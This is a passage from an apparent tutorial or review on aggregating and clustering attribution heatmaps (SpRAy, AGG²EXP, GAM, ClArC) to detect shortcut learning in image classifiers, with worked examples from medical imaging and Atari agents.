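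Another way to get an average is to make it part of the model. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, did this for chest X-rays, where organs lie in roughly the same place in every patient. For each disease, one part of their model produces a map $M(x)$ of the changes that would make the X-ray $x$ look free of the disease. A simple linear classifier then makes the prediction from a coarse version of that map. During training, a penalty pulls the maps of all patients with the disease towards a shared map $v$, called the class centre:

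$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert M(x) - v \rVert^2\big]$$

The $v$ that minimises this expression is the mean of the maps, so the class centre is a learned average. The penalty also makes the individual maps more alike, which should make the average more representative of them. Sun and colleagues tested the method by adding the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays as an artificial clue, and report that the global explanation identified it. The classifier receives only the maps, so they are faithful by construction to the last step of the model. They don't explain how the first part of the model, a deep network, turned the X-ray into a map.

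When no template exists, researchers can line up the heatmaps by shifting them. Wiggins, Firth and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Conformational Landscape of DNA Minicircles Through Atomic Force Microscopy*, classified microscope images of tiny DNA loops as circles, teardrops, rods or figures of eight. Because the loops had no standard position in the frame, the researchers centred each image's occlusion map on the centre of gravity of its top 5% of scores before averaging. They report that the averages highlighted the open centre of the circles, the narrow tip of the teardrops, the long axis of the rods and the crossing point of the figures of eight.

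If each heatmap has one bright spot at a random position, the ordinary average is flat, but this kind of recentring moves every spot to the middle and gives the average a sharp central peak. A bright centre is therefore no evidence that the model uses the same part of each loop. The differences in shape between the four averages are more informative, but they also need careful interpretation. The method as Wiggins and colleagues describe it shifts the maps without rotating them, so rods at random angles would average to something round.

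Aligning heatmaps by the object is safer than aligning them by the heatmap itself. Wiggins and colleagues could have done this, since elsewhere in the study they traced the outline of each loop and rotated the outlines to match one another. Applying the same shifts and rotations to the heatmaps would have kept the alignment from determining where bright spots appeared in the average. Recentred maps from a network trained on shuffled labels would also have been a useful control.

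### Adding up scores within named regions

Researchers can also match parts of images instead of pixels. They divide each image into named regions, such as "heart" or "mane", combine the scores within each region and average the results by name across images. The regions then work like the columns of a table.

Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models*, developed such a method, AGG²EXP, for models that label every voxel of a CT scan with an organ. A scan with 512 voxels along each side and 17 possible labels has more than two billion attribution scores, so averaging alone would not make them readable. The method has four steps:

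1. For each organ $a$, add up the model's scores for $a$ over the voxels it labelled as $a$, and compute how much every voxel in the scan contributed to this sum.
2. For each region $b$, compute the share of the total absolute attribution that lies inside it.
3. Average these shares over many scans.
4. Draw the resulting table of organs and regions as a grid or a network, and analyse it.

If $\phi_v^{a}$ is the score of voxel $v$ for organ $a$, the share in step 2 is

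$$e_{b \to a} = \frac{\sum_{v \in b} |\phi_v^{a}|}{\sum_{v} |\phi_v^{a}|}$$

The regions usually come from the model's own labels, but they can also come from a radiologist.

Before using the method, Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared ways of computing the voxel scores. They measured faithfulness by setting random groups of voxels to zero and correlating the drop in output with the scores. They also measured how much an explanation changed after they added slight noise to the scan. These are the results on a public set of 32 chest scans:

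| Attribution method | Faithfulness (high is better) | Change under noise (low is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.383 | 1.130 | 12 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.331 | 0.773 | 209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.213 | 0.848 | 210 |
| Kernel SHAP, one score per organ | 0.158 | 0.346 | 857 |
| Kernel SHAP, one score per cube | 0.038 | 0.157 | 4,278 |

They chose SmoothGrad as a compromise. Stability matters even when averaging over many scans, because the method drops the signs before adding, so noise accumulates instead of cancelling. Kernel SHAP's low faithfulness may be partly due to the test. A group of voxels scattered at random over the scan includes a similar number from every large block, so block scores are little help in predicting which group will matter more.

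The averaged shares showed that the model found ribs mostly from the ribs themselves, but also relied heavily on the heart and lungs to find the pulmonary vein. It used little context for the trachea and almost only context for the lungs. These shares depend partly on size, since a large region collects more of any attribution spread evenly over the scan. Printing each region's share of the volume beside its share of the attribution would help.

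Chrabaszcz and colleagues also used the shares from single scans to look for unusual cases, which an average over all patients would have hidden. An algorithm learned the normal pattern for each organ from the training scans and gave each of 127 scans from a private collection an anomaly score. In the scans with the highest scores for the lower right lobe of the lung, radiologists had described severe changes in or near that lung. On the public test scans, the anomaly score was significantly correlated with how well the model's labels matched the correct ones.

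Hinns and Martens applied the same idea to ordinary photographs in their Segment Attribution Tables. A separate segmentation model first finds named parts in each image. For part $k$, which covers the set of pixels $S_k$, the table records the mean score per pixel:

$$\bar{a}_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{p \in S_k} A_p$$

Here $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$. If the scores are signed, Hinns and Martens take the absolute value after averaging, so a part with equally strong evidence for and against the class scores zero. The mean per pixel favours small regions, whereas the sum in AGG²EXP favours large ones. For example, if a watermark has 10 pixels that score 0.5 each and a patch of grass has 1,000 pixels that score 0.01 each, the grass has the larger sum (10 versus 5), but the watermark's mean is 50 times higher.

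Many images lack some of the parts, just as many words are absent from most documents. Relative aggregation averages a part's scores only over the images that contain it, while absolute aggregation counts a zero for each image that doesn't. Relative aggregation is better for finding rare artefacts, but it can rank a part highly even if the segmentation model found it in only two or three images.

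Hinns and Martens tested the tables on photographs of people performing actions, where the training images nearly always showed an action in the same surroundings, such as climbing on a rock wall. They trained one network on these images and a second on a mixture that included other surroundings. They made six tables, one for each of three actions in each network, and the person was the most influential part in only one. The second network gave more weight to the person and generally less to rock, water and sea, as one would expect if the tables reflect what the networks use.

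They also trained networks to distinguish zebras from horses after adding a watermark to a random corner of some zebra photographs. The share of watermarked zebras varied from network to network. They then compared each network's accuracy on test images with and without the watermark, which is in effect an ablation. The tables showed a strong influence of the watermark from a share of about 15% upwards. Accuracy stayed fairly stable up to 25%, where it differed by 3.6 percentage points between the two sets of test images. At the highest share, the difference was 50 points, because the network classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every other image as a horse.

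The table has a single row for this watermark, whereas a pixel average would have split it among four corners. Hinns and Martens conclude that the tables can reveal reliance on an artefact before it affects accuracy. This is plausible because a watermark can raise the zebra score in many images without changing the label. But the tables could also have overstated the watermark's influence at 15%, and accuracy is too coarse to distinguish the two explanations. Comparing each image's zebra score with and without the watermark would show which is correct.

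The test was also somewhat favourable to the method, because "watermark" was on the list of 12 parts the researchers gave the segmentation model to find. They drew up the original list with suggestions from ChatGPT and replaced "neck" with "watermark" for this experiment. Someone who does not suspect a watermark may leave it off the list, and its pixels would then count as background or not at all. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that the tables depend on good segmentation and that choosing the parts takes expert oversight.

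### What a mean map hides

Even with perfect alignment, very different sets of heatmaps can have the same mean. Engelmann and colleagues point out that a region can look the same in the mean whether every heatmap marks it evenly or each marks a different spot within it. In the retina, moderate brightness across the mean heatmap for diabetic retinopathy could mean that the model uses the tissue's general appearance, or that it finds a few haemorrhages in a different place in each eye. The researchers suggest computing the variance or interquartile range at each pixel as well as the mean, and mention the median and other quantiles as alternatives, but leave this for future work.

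A small example shows how these measures differ. Suppose a region has ten pixels and there are 100 heatmaps. In one set, every pixel scores 0.1 in every heatmap. In the other, each heatmap has a single pixel with a score of 1 and nine with 0, and each pixel takes its turn in ten of the heatmaps. Every pixel in the region then has these values:

| Measure | Faint everywhere | One bright spot that moves |
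|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 0.1 | 1 |

The variance, the median and the 95th percentile all separate the two sets. The interquartile range fails because it ignores the top quarter of the scores, and each pixel is bright in only a tenth of the heatmaps. A high percentile can also miss rare features. If 8% of images carry a watermark, split equally among four corners, each corner has it in 2% of images, so the 99th percentile shows it but the 95th does not. A map of the maximum would miss nothing, but it would also show every stray pixel in thousands of noisy heatmaps. Using the variance avoids having to choose a percentile, but the variance is also low for features that appear very rarely.

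None of these measures shows which pixels are bright together. Suppose all ten pixels score 1 in 10 of the 100 heatmaps and 0 in the other 90. Each pixel has the same mean (0.1), variance (0.09) and 95th percentile (1) as with the moving spot. But here the model uses the whole region in a tenth of the images and none of it in the rest, which may mean it has two ways of reaching the same answer. Telling these cases apart requires comparing whole heatmaps with one another before averaging them.

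## Grouping heatmaps to find different strategies

Clustering algorithms automatically group similar heatmaps, so a researcher can inspect or average each group separately. For example, if a classifier recognises half the horse photographs by the rider and half by a fence in the background, separate averages show the two strategies, while the overall average shows a combination that the classifier may never use.

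*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the best-known method of this kind for images. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. Researchers use the name for models that get the right answer by relying on an artefact.

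### The steps of Spectral Relevance Analysis

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small grid, such as 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the scores within each cell.
3. Build a graph that links each heatmap to the $k$ heatmaps most similar to it.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix.
5. Estimate the number of groups from a jump in the eigenvalues, and use the eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a group.
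6. Look at the images and heatmaps in each group to work out what they have in common.

Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 7 for 1,000 images. The entry $w_{ij}$ of the matrix $W$ is 1 if either heatmap is among the other's nearest neighbours and 0 if not. $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links, and the Laplacian is $L = D - W$. If we give each heatmap $i$ a number $y_i$, then

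$$y^{\top} L\, y = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j)^2$$

This sum is zero when linked heatmaps have the same number. If the graph has groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, and $L$ has exactly one zero eigenvalue per group.

Suppose three heatmaps mark a corner and are all linked to one another, while two others mark a horse and are linked only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros mean there are two groups. Adding one link between the groups changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large gap after the second still indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.52 has negative values for the three corner heatmaps and positive values for the other two, so its signs separate the two groups.

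The gap disappears when the groups overlap too much. Lapuschkin and colleagues show this with points drawn from four bell curves centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the four smallest eigenvalues are zero. At 0.4 they are not all zero, but the gap is still clear. At 0.8 there is no distinct gap, although the data still come from four sources.

### Four strategies for horses

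The study compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC, the benchmark with the watermarked horses. The network was trained on ImageNet and then adapted to PASCAL VOC. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that describes small patches of the image by their edges. It summarises the patches separately for the whole image, three strips and four quarters, then passes the summaries to a linear model. This design makes it easy for the classifier to exploit a clue that always appears in the same place.

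The network had a much higher mean average precision over the 20 classes, 72.12 compared with 59.99 for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures how well a model ranks images that contain the object above those that don't. On horses, however, the two scored almost the same, with 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the classifier, so these scores gave no reason to suspect that they recognised horses differently.

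The network's average heatmap was brightest around the centre of the image, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest at the bottom and bottom left, where the watermark appears. This watermark is a source tag naming the website that a photograph came from. A plain average was enough to expose this artefact because the tag stays in roughly the same place, but it was much less suited to showing what the classifier used in photographs without the tag.

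SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector heatmaps:

- horses with riders
- hurdles and other surroundings of competitive riding
- the source tag in portrait photographs
- the source tag in landscape photographs

For the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps, the eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and the fourth. For the network's heatmaps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The same was true when the researchers clustered the photographs themselves, and that clustering arranged them mainly by scene and colour. The four groups therefore reflect something about the Fisher vector classifier and not just differences between the pictures.

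Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited some images. Removing the tag from a horse photograph greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's score, and in their examples it no longer recognised the horse. The network's score hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly predicted no horse, but adding the tag made it predict "horse".

These are selected examples, and the study does not describe erasing a similar patch elsewhere as a control. But general damage to an image is unlikely to make a classifier label a car as a horse. Results on the whole test set also agree with the edits. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

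Such a comparison needs the heatmaps as well, because a model may find more of the horses in photographs with hurdles without using the hurdles themselves. Both models did better on these photographs, but the network's heatmaps marked the horses and the riders' knees rather than the hurdles. Horses jumping a hurdle are often photographed from the front, and this view may have helped the network. Painting out the hurdles would have tested this explanation directly.

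The researchers already knew about the source tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so the horse result is not a blind test of SpRAy. SpRAy also drew attention to boats, which the Fisher vector classifier recognised mainly by the water around them. A boat that blocked the view of the water often counted as evidence against "boat".

### Padding around aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the smallest eigenvalues for all 20 classes to choose which ones to inspect. They used a normalised Laplacian because the classes have different numbers of images. The eigenvalues for the network's aeroplane heatmaps had unusually large gaps between them, and one small group of these heatmaps marked the top and bottom edges of the image.

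The cause was a routine step in preparing the data. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photos into squares by copying the edge pixels outwards. In photos of aeroplanes against a clear sky, this padding creates smooth blue strips above and below the picture. The network had learned to treat these strips as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

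They tested the finding by making the images square in five other ways and measuring the change in the aeroplane score. Every alternative lowered the average score for photographs of aeroplanes. Random noise lowered it most, and a plain strip in a random colour lowered it less. A sky-blue strip lowered it less than cropping the photograph did. Mirroring the picture at its edges may have lowered the score because it can repeat structures such as clouds.

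The noise result alone would be weak evidence, because it could be due to distribution shift. The results for photographs without aeroplanes are more convincing, because adding plain strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. The plain strips also had a larger effect in about 3,800 landscape photographs, where they go at the top and bottom, than in about 900 portrait photographs, where they go at the sides. This matches the heatmaps, which were brightest at the top and bottom.

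Lapuschkin and colleagues add that the network did not mainly depend on the padding to recognise aeroplanes. The scores inside the aeroplane's bounding box were still high relative to those outside it. Clustering had found a real but secondary strategy, which averaging all the aeroplane heatmaps could easily have hidden.

They also applied SpRAy to 931 moments from one game of Breakout. The heatmaps formed two or three groups that followed the phases of the game. One group contained early moments when the wall was mostly intact, and another contained late moments when the ball was bouncing above it. The groups show that the heatmaps change as the game progresses, but they don't show that the program was aiming for a tunnel, the interpretation that Atrey and colleagues questioned.

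### Grouping samples by their feature rankings

Samples in a table can be grouped by how they rank the features. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to do this, Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*. GAM first divides each sample's absolute scores by their total.

GAM then measures how far apart two rankings are. In one version, if the shares are $a$ for one sample and $b$ for another, the distance is

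$$d(a,b) = \sum_{i<j} (a_i b_i)(a_j b_j)\; I_{ij}$$

where $I_{ij}$ is 1 if the samples rank features $i$ and $j$ in opposite orders and 0 otherwise. Swapping two important features therefore costs more than swapping two minor ones. For example, the distance from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) is 0.0324, but the distance to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) is only 0.0009.

A clustering algorithm called K-medoids then divides the samples into $K$ groups and represents each group by the explanation of its most central member. GAM outputs this explanation along with the group's size, which shows how many samples the explanation is meant to cover. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest choosing an initial $K$ with the silhouette score, which measures how much closer samples are to their own group than to the others.

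One test of GAM used simulated data with two features, A and B. Only A predicted the class in some samples, and only B did in the rest. A small network trained on this data was 99% accurate, and LIME was used to explain its predictions for 2,000 test samples. The silhouette score was highest for two groups.

| Data | Share of A in the group's explanation | Share of B | Samples in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
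| A predictive in 50% of samples | 0.93 | 0.07 | 953 |
| | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1,047 |
| A predictive in 75% of samples | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1,436 |
| | 0.13 | 0.87 | 564 |

The group sizes are close to the true proportions. If every sample in the first dataset had the same shares as its group's explanation, an overall average would give A about 0.47 and B about 0.53. That average would suggest that the network uses both features about equally in each prediction, which is wrong for every prediction.

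But this was an easy test for the clustering. With only two features, any two samples that rank the same feature first have a distance of zero, so the best division into two groups separates the samples by their top feature. Counting how often each feature ranks first would have produced the same group sizes.

The distance can also be larger for similar explanations than for opposite ones, because it multiplies the two samples' shares. It is about 0.062 between the nearly identical explanations (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), but only about 0.003 between the nearly opposite ones (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95). With many features, GAM could therefore separate samples whose explanations hardly differ.

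Using real data, Ibrahim and colleagues found three groups among 1,000 samples for a network that classified mushrooms as poisonous or edible. With DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each input with a reference, spore-print colour was the most important feature for 54% of the samples and odour for the rest. However, the three groups shared on average 8 of their top 10 features, so they may be three strategies or one strategy that varies gradually from mushroom to mushroom. The silhouette score cannot settle this because it is only defined for two or more groups, but the eigenvalues in SpRAy can at least indicate that there is only one group.

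### Using the groups to correct a model

A researcher who has found a group of images with an artefact may want the model to stop using that artefact. The simplest remedy is to delete those images and retrain, but this throws away useful content and may take a lot of compute. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) presents alternatives for models trained on datasets as large as ImageNet.

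Inspecting the groups in every ImageNet class by hand would take too long, so they extended SpRAy with an automatic score that helps identify the affected classes. They expect such artefacts to be harder to detect than backdoors, which are patterns an attacker plants in the training data. A backdoor overrides the genuine evidence in an image, whereas a source tag usually appears with a real horse and has a weaker effect.

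Once they have found an artefact, they look for it in the activations of one of the network's layers. A linear classifier learns to separate images with the artefact from images without it, and its weights give a direction $v$. One correction method, P-ClArC, adds a step after that layer which changes the activations $a$ to

$$a' = a - v v^{\top}(a - z)$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the mean activation of images without the artefact. This sets the component along $v$ to its mean value for unaffected images and leaves the rest of $a$ unchanged. It is an ablation inside the network, with $z$ supplying the replacement value. Another method, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to images of every class and continues training, so that it no longer helps to predict the label. Anders and colleagues report that their methods significantly reduced reliance on artefacts in models trained on ImageNet and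 on datasets of faces and skin lesions.

### A test with known artefacts

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested whether SpRAy's groups are accurate enough for such corrections. They used five image datasets, each with two classes and a known artefact.

For four of the datasets, they built two versions with 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in one class and 2% in the other have the artefact. In the asymmetric version, half the images in one class and 2% in the other have it. Each rare combination of class and artefact therefore has just ten images, eight for training and two for validation. The fifth dataset, Follicles, was too small for this, so they used it unchanged.

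Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 on each version and used SpRAy to label which images had the artefact. The table shows what share of the images labelled as a rare combination really belonged to it. It gives two figures where both classes have a rare combination.

| Dataset and task | Artefact | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: is the square dark or bright? | Background brightness | 100% and 82% | 100% |
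| CelebA: is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% | No usable groups |
| CelebA: is the person blond? | Gender | No usable groups | No usable groups |
| Camelyon17: does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour tint from the hospital | 73% in one class, none in the other | 82% |
| Follicles: how mature is the follicle? | Size | 76% and 63% (single version) | |

SpRAy was reliable only for Squares, an artificial dataset with a very simple artefact. In the watermark dataset, every photograph has a watermark and only its opacity varies. This may explain why SpRAy did poorly there, even though it handled the source tags well in 2019. The 20% figure means that SpRAy assigned 30 images to a combination with ten real members, and only six of the 30 belonged there.

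The researchers then tried to correct the networks, once with the true labels and once with SpRAy's. They measured average group accuracy, which weights the four combinations of class and artefact equally. Four of the five correction methods need group labels. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination, and Group DRO gives more weight to combinations where the network does badly. RR-ClArC, a later relative of P-ClArC, penalises the network during training for responding to the artefact's direction.

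The fifth method, CFKD, doesn't use group labels. It generates altered images that change the network's prediction, asks a teacher whether the true class has changed, and trains the network on the images whose true class hasn't changed. The table shows the mean results over the five versions for which SpRAy gave usable labels in both classes.

| Correction | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
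| None | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (no group labels) | 85.0% | 85.0% |

On average, SpRAy's labels lowered each method's score by one to four percentage points, so even inaccurate groups were often good enough to improve the network. But these averages exclude the four versions where the clustering failed, and individual results varied widely. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC gained 7 points on the symmetric version of Squares, where the labels were almost perfect, and lost 11 on Follicles. Delzer and Bender attribute much of this instability to choosing the final model using validation data that had only two images per rare combination. That explanation fits Squares better than Follicles, which has more validation images.

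CFKD's advantage also comes partly from extra information. In these experiments, a model trained on balanced data took the place of a human expert as the teacher, and the other methods had no access to that model.

When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, automatic clustering almost never produced labels good enough for the corrections, so they plotted the heatmaps as points in two dimensions and drew the groups by hand. They tried many settings, and the choice of network layer mattered most. For the Squares dataset, a middle layer worked better than one near the output, but the other datasets usually needed a late layer. They doubt that someone who didn't know the artefact in advance could reproduce the groups.

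Sometimes SpRAy found features other than the intended ones. In Camelyon17, it separated out a few images that had a black bar across them, and in the task about blond hair, it grouped photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat these cases as failures because the groups did not match their labels, but an auditor might consider them successes. The black bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so the network could have learned to use it. Adding the bar to images of cancer would have shown whether it did.

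### Position, noise and rare strategies

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so the images must be roughly aligned. The source tag formed two groups in the horse study, probably because resizing puts it in different parts of the grid for portrait and landscape photographs. An artefact that can appear anywhere might not form a group. A coarse grid helps with small shifts, and Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 cells. Another option, which Delzer and Bender tested, is to compute attributions for a later layer and average each channel over all positions. This records which patterns the network used but not where they were.

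Rare strategies are also hard to find because they produce few heatmaps. If each of 1,000 heatmaps links to seven others, five identical ones must also link to heatmaps outside their group, so they can never form a separate one. An artefact in 0.5% of the images could therefore go unnoticed even if the heatmaps were perfect. Analysing one class at a time helps if the artefact is concentrated in that class, because it then appears in a larger share of the images. But the ten unusual images among 500 in Delzer and Bender's datasets would still need to resemble one another closely to form a group, and the researchers suspect that many of them were too varied.

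Noise blurs the boundaries between groups, as with the four bell curves, but heatmaps that look clean don't necessarily cluster well. Delzer and Bender often got good groups from rough-looking heatmaps on Squares and poor groups from readable ones on CelebA. They suggest that heatmaps need to be consistent within each strategy and clearly different between strategies, whether or not a person finds them convincing.

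Researchers often have to judge how many groups there are. The horse heatmaps had gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues, and UMAP, one of the programs Delzer and Bender used to plot their data, tended to break large groups into smaller ones. A researcher can repeat the analysis on random halves of the data and keep only the groups that appear in both. Comparing the model with a second one on the same images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, helps identify groups that exist only because the photographs differ.

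## Testing one named finding by a targeted change

An ablation curve tests a whole ranking of features, but people who study averaged or clustered heatmaps usually draw a single conclusion, such as "the model uses the bladder". That conclusion can be wrong even if the ranking produces a good curve, because other features near the top may account for the drop in the model's score, so testing it requires an experiment designed for that purpose.

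### Remove, keep, add and control

The claim must first be specific enough for a test to disprove. Atrey and colleagues recommend a template with three blanks: the heatmap marks some concept, so the program has learned some representation of it, which results in some behaviour. For example, a researcher might write that the heatmaps mark the bladder, so the network uses the bladder's appearance, so accuracy should fall by at least five percentage points when the bladder is missing. Writing this down before the test prevents the researcher from trying ten organs and reporting the one with the largest drop. Testing on different images from those that suggested the claim also helps.

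Four changes to the images then test different parts of the claim:

- Remove the bladder and leave everything else. A drop suggests that the network depends on it, but the absence of a drop may only mean that another region contains the same information.
- Keep the bladder and remove everything else. High accuracy shows that the bladder is enough, though the network may not need it.
- Add the bladder from one scan to a scan where it does not belong. If the prediction changes to match the added bladder, general damage to the image is an unlikely explanation.
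- Apply the same removal to a region of equal size elsewhere, as a control. Only a drop beyond the control's supports the claim.

The source-tag test on horse photographs used two of these changes, removing the tag from horses and adding it to a car.

A change can also affect more than the researcher intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, like reaching for one switch and also pressing the one next to it.

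### Prostate scans before and after radiation

An MR-Linac combines an MRI scanner with a radiation source, so it produces a new scan at every treatment session. Park, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected such scans from 761 patients with prostate cancer for *AI-based detection of temporal changes in MR-Linac images*. Nearly all the patients had five sessions, usually about two days apart. The researchers trained a network to identify which of two scans of the same patient came first.

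The researchers trained one version of the model on pairs from the first and last sessions, then trained it further on pairs from all sessions to get a second version. On 152 held-out patients, the first version was 95% accurate and the second 91%. A radiologist with over 15 years of experience was 82% accurate on the first-and-last pairs.

Park and colleagues computed heatmaps to find where the network detected a difference, using a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location by its own gradient. According to the supplement to their preprint, they warped the first-session scans of all test patients to a common shape to make an atlas of average anatomy. They then moved each patient's heatmap into the atlas and took the mean.

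The mean map was brightest at the bladder and at the pubic symphysis, the joint at the front of the pelvis, though the colour also extended over the prostate. The radiologist recorded where each patient's heatmap peaked. According to the preprint, the peak included the pubic symphysis in more than half of the patients and the inside of the bladder in nearly half, but part of the prostate in fewer than a fifth.

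The researchers then altered the scans in four ways, using a segmentation network to find the organs. They blanked out an organ along its outline, blanked out a box around it, kept only the organ, or replaced the scan with the organ's silhouette. The table gives the resulting accuracies, calculated from the reported baselines and differences. "First–last" and "all" refer to the two versions of the network.

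| Input | Prostate: first–last | Prostate: all | Bladder: first–last | Bladder: all | Both: first–last | Both: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ blanked out by outline | 92% | 90% | 93% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| Organ blanked out by box | 88% | 87% | 91% | 83% | 75% | 66% |
| Only the organ left | 92% | 81% | 86% | 77% | 92% | 83% |
| Only the silhouette left | 90% | 75% | 74% | 62% | 86% | 79% |

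Blanking out an organ by its outline leaves some information about it, because the hole has the organ's shape. Between the first and last sessions, the average prostate grew and the average bladder shrank. The network could therefore infer the order of two sessions from the sizes of the holes. According to the preprint, the researchers widened the masks by two voxels on every side to cover the organ's edge, but a larger organ still leaves a larger hole.

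A box hides the organ's outline, and accuracy fell further with boxes in every comparison. Park and colleagues interpret this as evidence that shape matters. But a box also removes the tissue between the organ and the box's corners, which could explain some of the drop. A box fitted to the organ also leaves some information about size, because larger organs get larger boxes. Using the same box on both of a patient's scans would remove that information.

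The last two rows help separate size from brightness by comparing an organ kept alone with its silhouette, which keeps the organ's shape and position but removes its brightness and texture. For the first–last network, using the silhouette lowers accuracy from 92% to 90% for the prostate and from 86% to 74% for the bladder. So prostate size is nearly enough for comparing the first and last scans, while brightness or texture adds much more information for the bladder. On pairs from all sessions, where the changes are smaller, the interior adds 6 percentage points for the prostate and 15 for the bladder.

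These differences do not measure everything the interior could contribute. The prostate also darkened during treatment, and if darkening and growth usually occur together, either one may be enough to order the scans. Giving the network only a small cube of fixed size from the middle of the prostate would show how well it can order them from brightness and texture without size. The silhouettes may also reflect more than shape, because the segmentation network drew them from the image, and a change in brightness could move the outline of an organ that had not grown.

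Bladder size was a concern because it depends on how much a patient has drunk. Park and colleagues conclude from the silhouettes that bladder size is not a main reason for the network's performance. The 74% accuracy is much lower than 95% but well above the 50% expected from guessing, so bladder size can still contribute.

The all-pairs network is the relevant one for the claim that "the model reads the bladder", because the heatmaps came from it. Blanking out the bladder by its outline lowered the network's accuracy by 4 points, while blanking out the prostate lowered it by only 1, which agrees with the heatmaps. But the prostate alone gave higher accuracy than the bladder alone, 81% against 77%. Both results can be true if the prostate contains more information overall but most of it is also available from the rest of the scan.

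Covering both organs with boxes caused a drop of 25 points, compared with 4 and 8 points for covering each one separately, which also suggests that the model can partly compensate for losing one organ by using the other. But covering both removes more of the scan, and the study has no control region of equal size to show how much of the drop comes from the larger area. Park and colleagues report all the differences as statistically significant, even one that rounds to zero, so significance does little to show which differences matter.

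It is also unclear from the study whether the researchers retrained the network for each kind of input. Retraining seems more likely, because 90 percent accuracy on bare silhouettes would be surprising for a network trained only on ordinary scans. If they did retrain it, the table is weaker evidence about the original network.

No condition tested the pubic symphysis on its own, although it was one of the two brightest places on the mean map. The preprint connected it with reports of bone changes after radiotherapy and suggested that the network might be detecting side effects. The published article says more cautiously that the joint may only provide context. Blanking out the joint, and separately blanking out an equally large piece of bone elsewhere for comparison, would show whether the network uses the joint at all.

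Park and colleagues included a different kind of control. They gave the network a planning scan and the scan from the first session, both taken before any radiation, and expected it to guess. It was 39% accurate, with an AUC of 0.34 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.40). A network that was guessing would have an AUC near 0.5. This one tended to put the scans in the wrong order, so something differed consistently between the two visits even without radiation. Park and colleagues nevertheless take the poor performance as a sign that radiation causes the changes the network detects.

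They also tested the radiologist, in place of the network, on only a box around the area that the heatmap marked. The radiologist ordered 72% of the pairs correctly from the boxes, compared with 82% from full scans, and usually gave the reason that part of the prostate had become darker. The boxes therefore contained useful evidence, but boxes of the same size around the centre of the scan might have contained it too, since the researchers had centred every scan on the prostate.

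A test that adds a feature would also be useful. The researchers could paste the prostate from a patient's last scan into the first scan and see whether the network's prediction reverses, then do the same with the bladder.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Removing part of a scan leaves an image unlike any real patient's scan. Atrey and colleagues avoided this problem in video games by using Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the score and the positions of objects directly. The game then draws the altered scene. They used Toybox to test three claims, based on heatmaps, about trained game-playing programs.

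The first claim tested was that a program playing Breakout aims at tunnels through the wall. Besides mirroring the bricks, the researchers shifted them sideways in small steps. The heatmap's colour around the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The strength of the colour therefore depended on the tunnel's location, so it was poor evidence that the program recognised tunnels. The program might still have aimed at some tunnels, since the test measured the heatmap and not where the program sent the ball.

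The other two claims came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The heatmaps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player, which suggested that the program used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number at similar intervals.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
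- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

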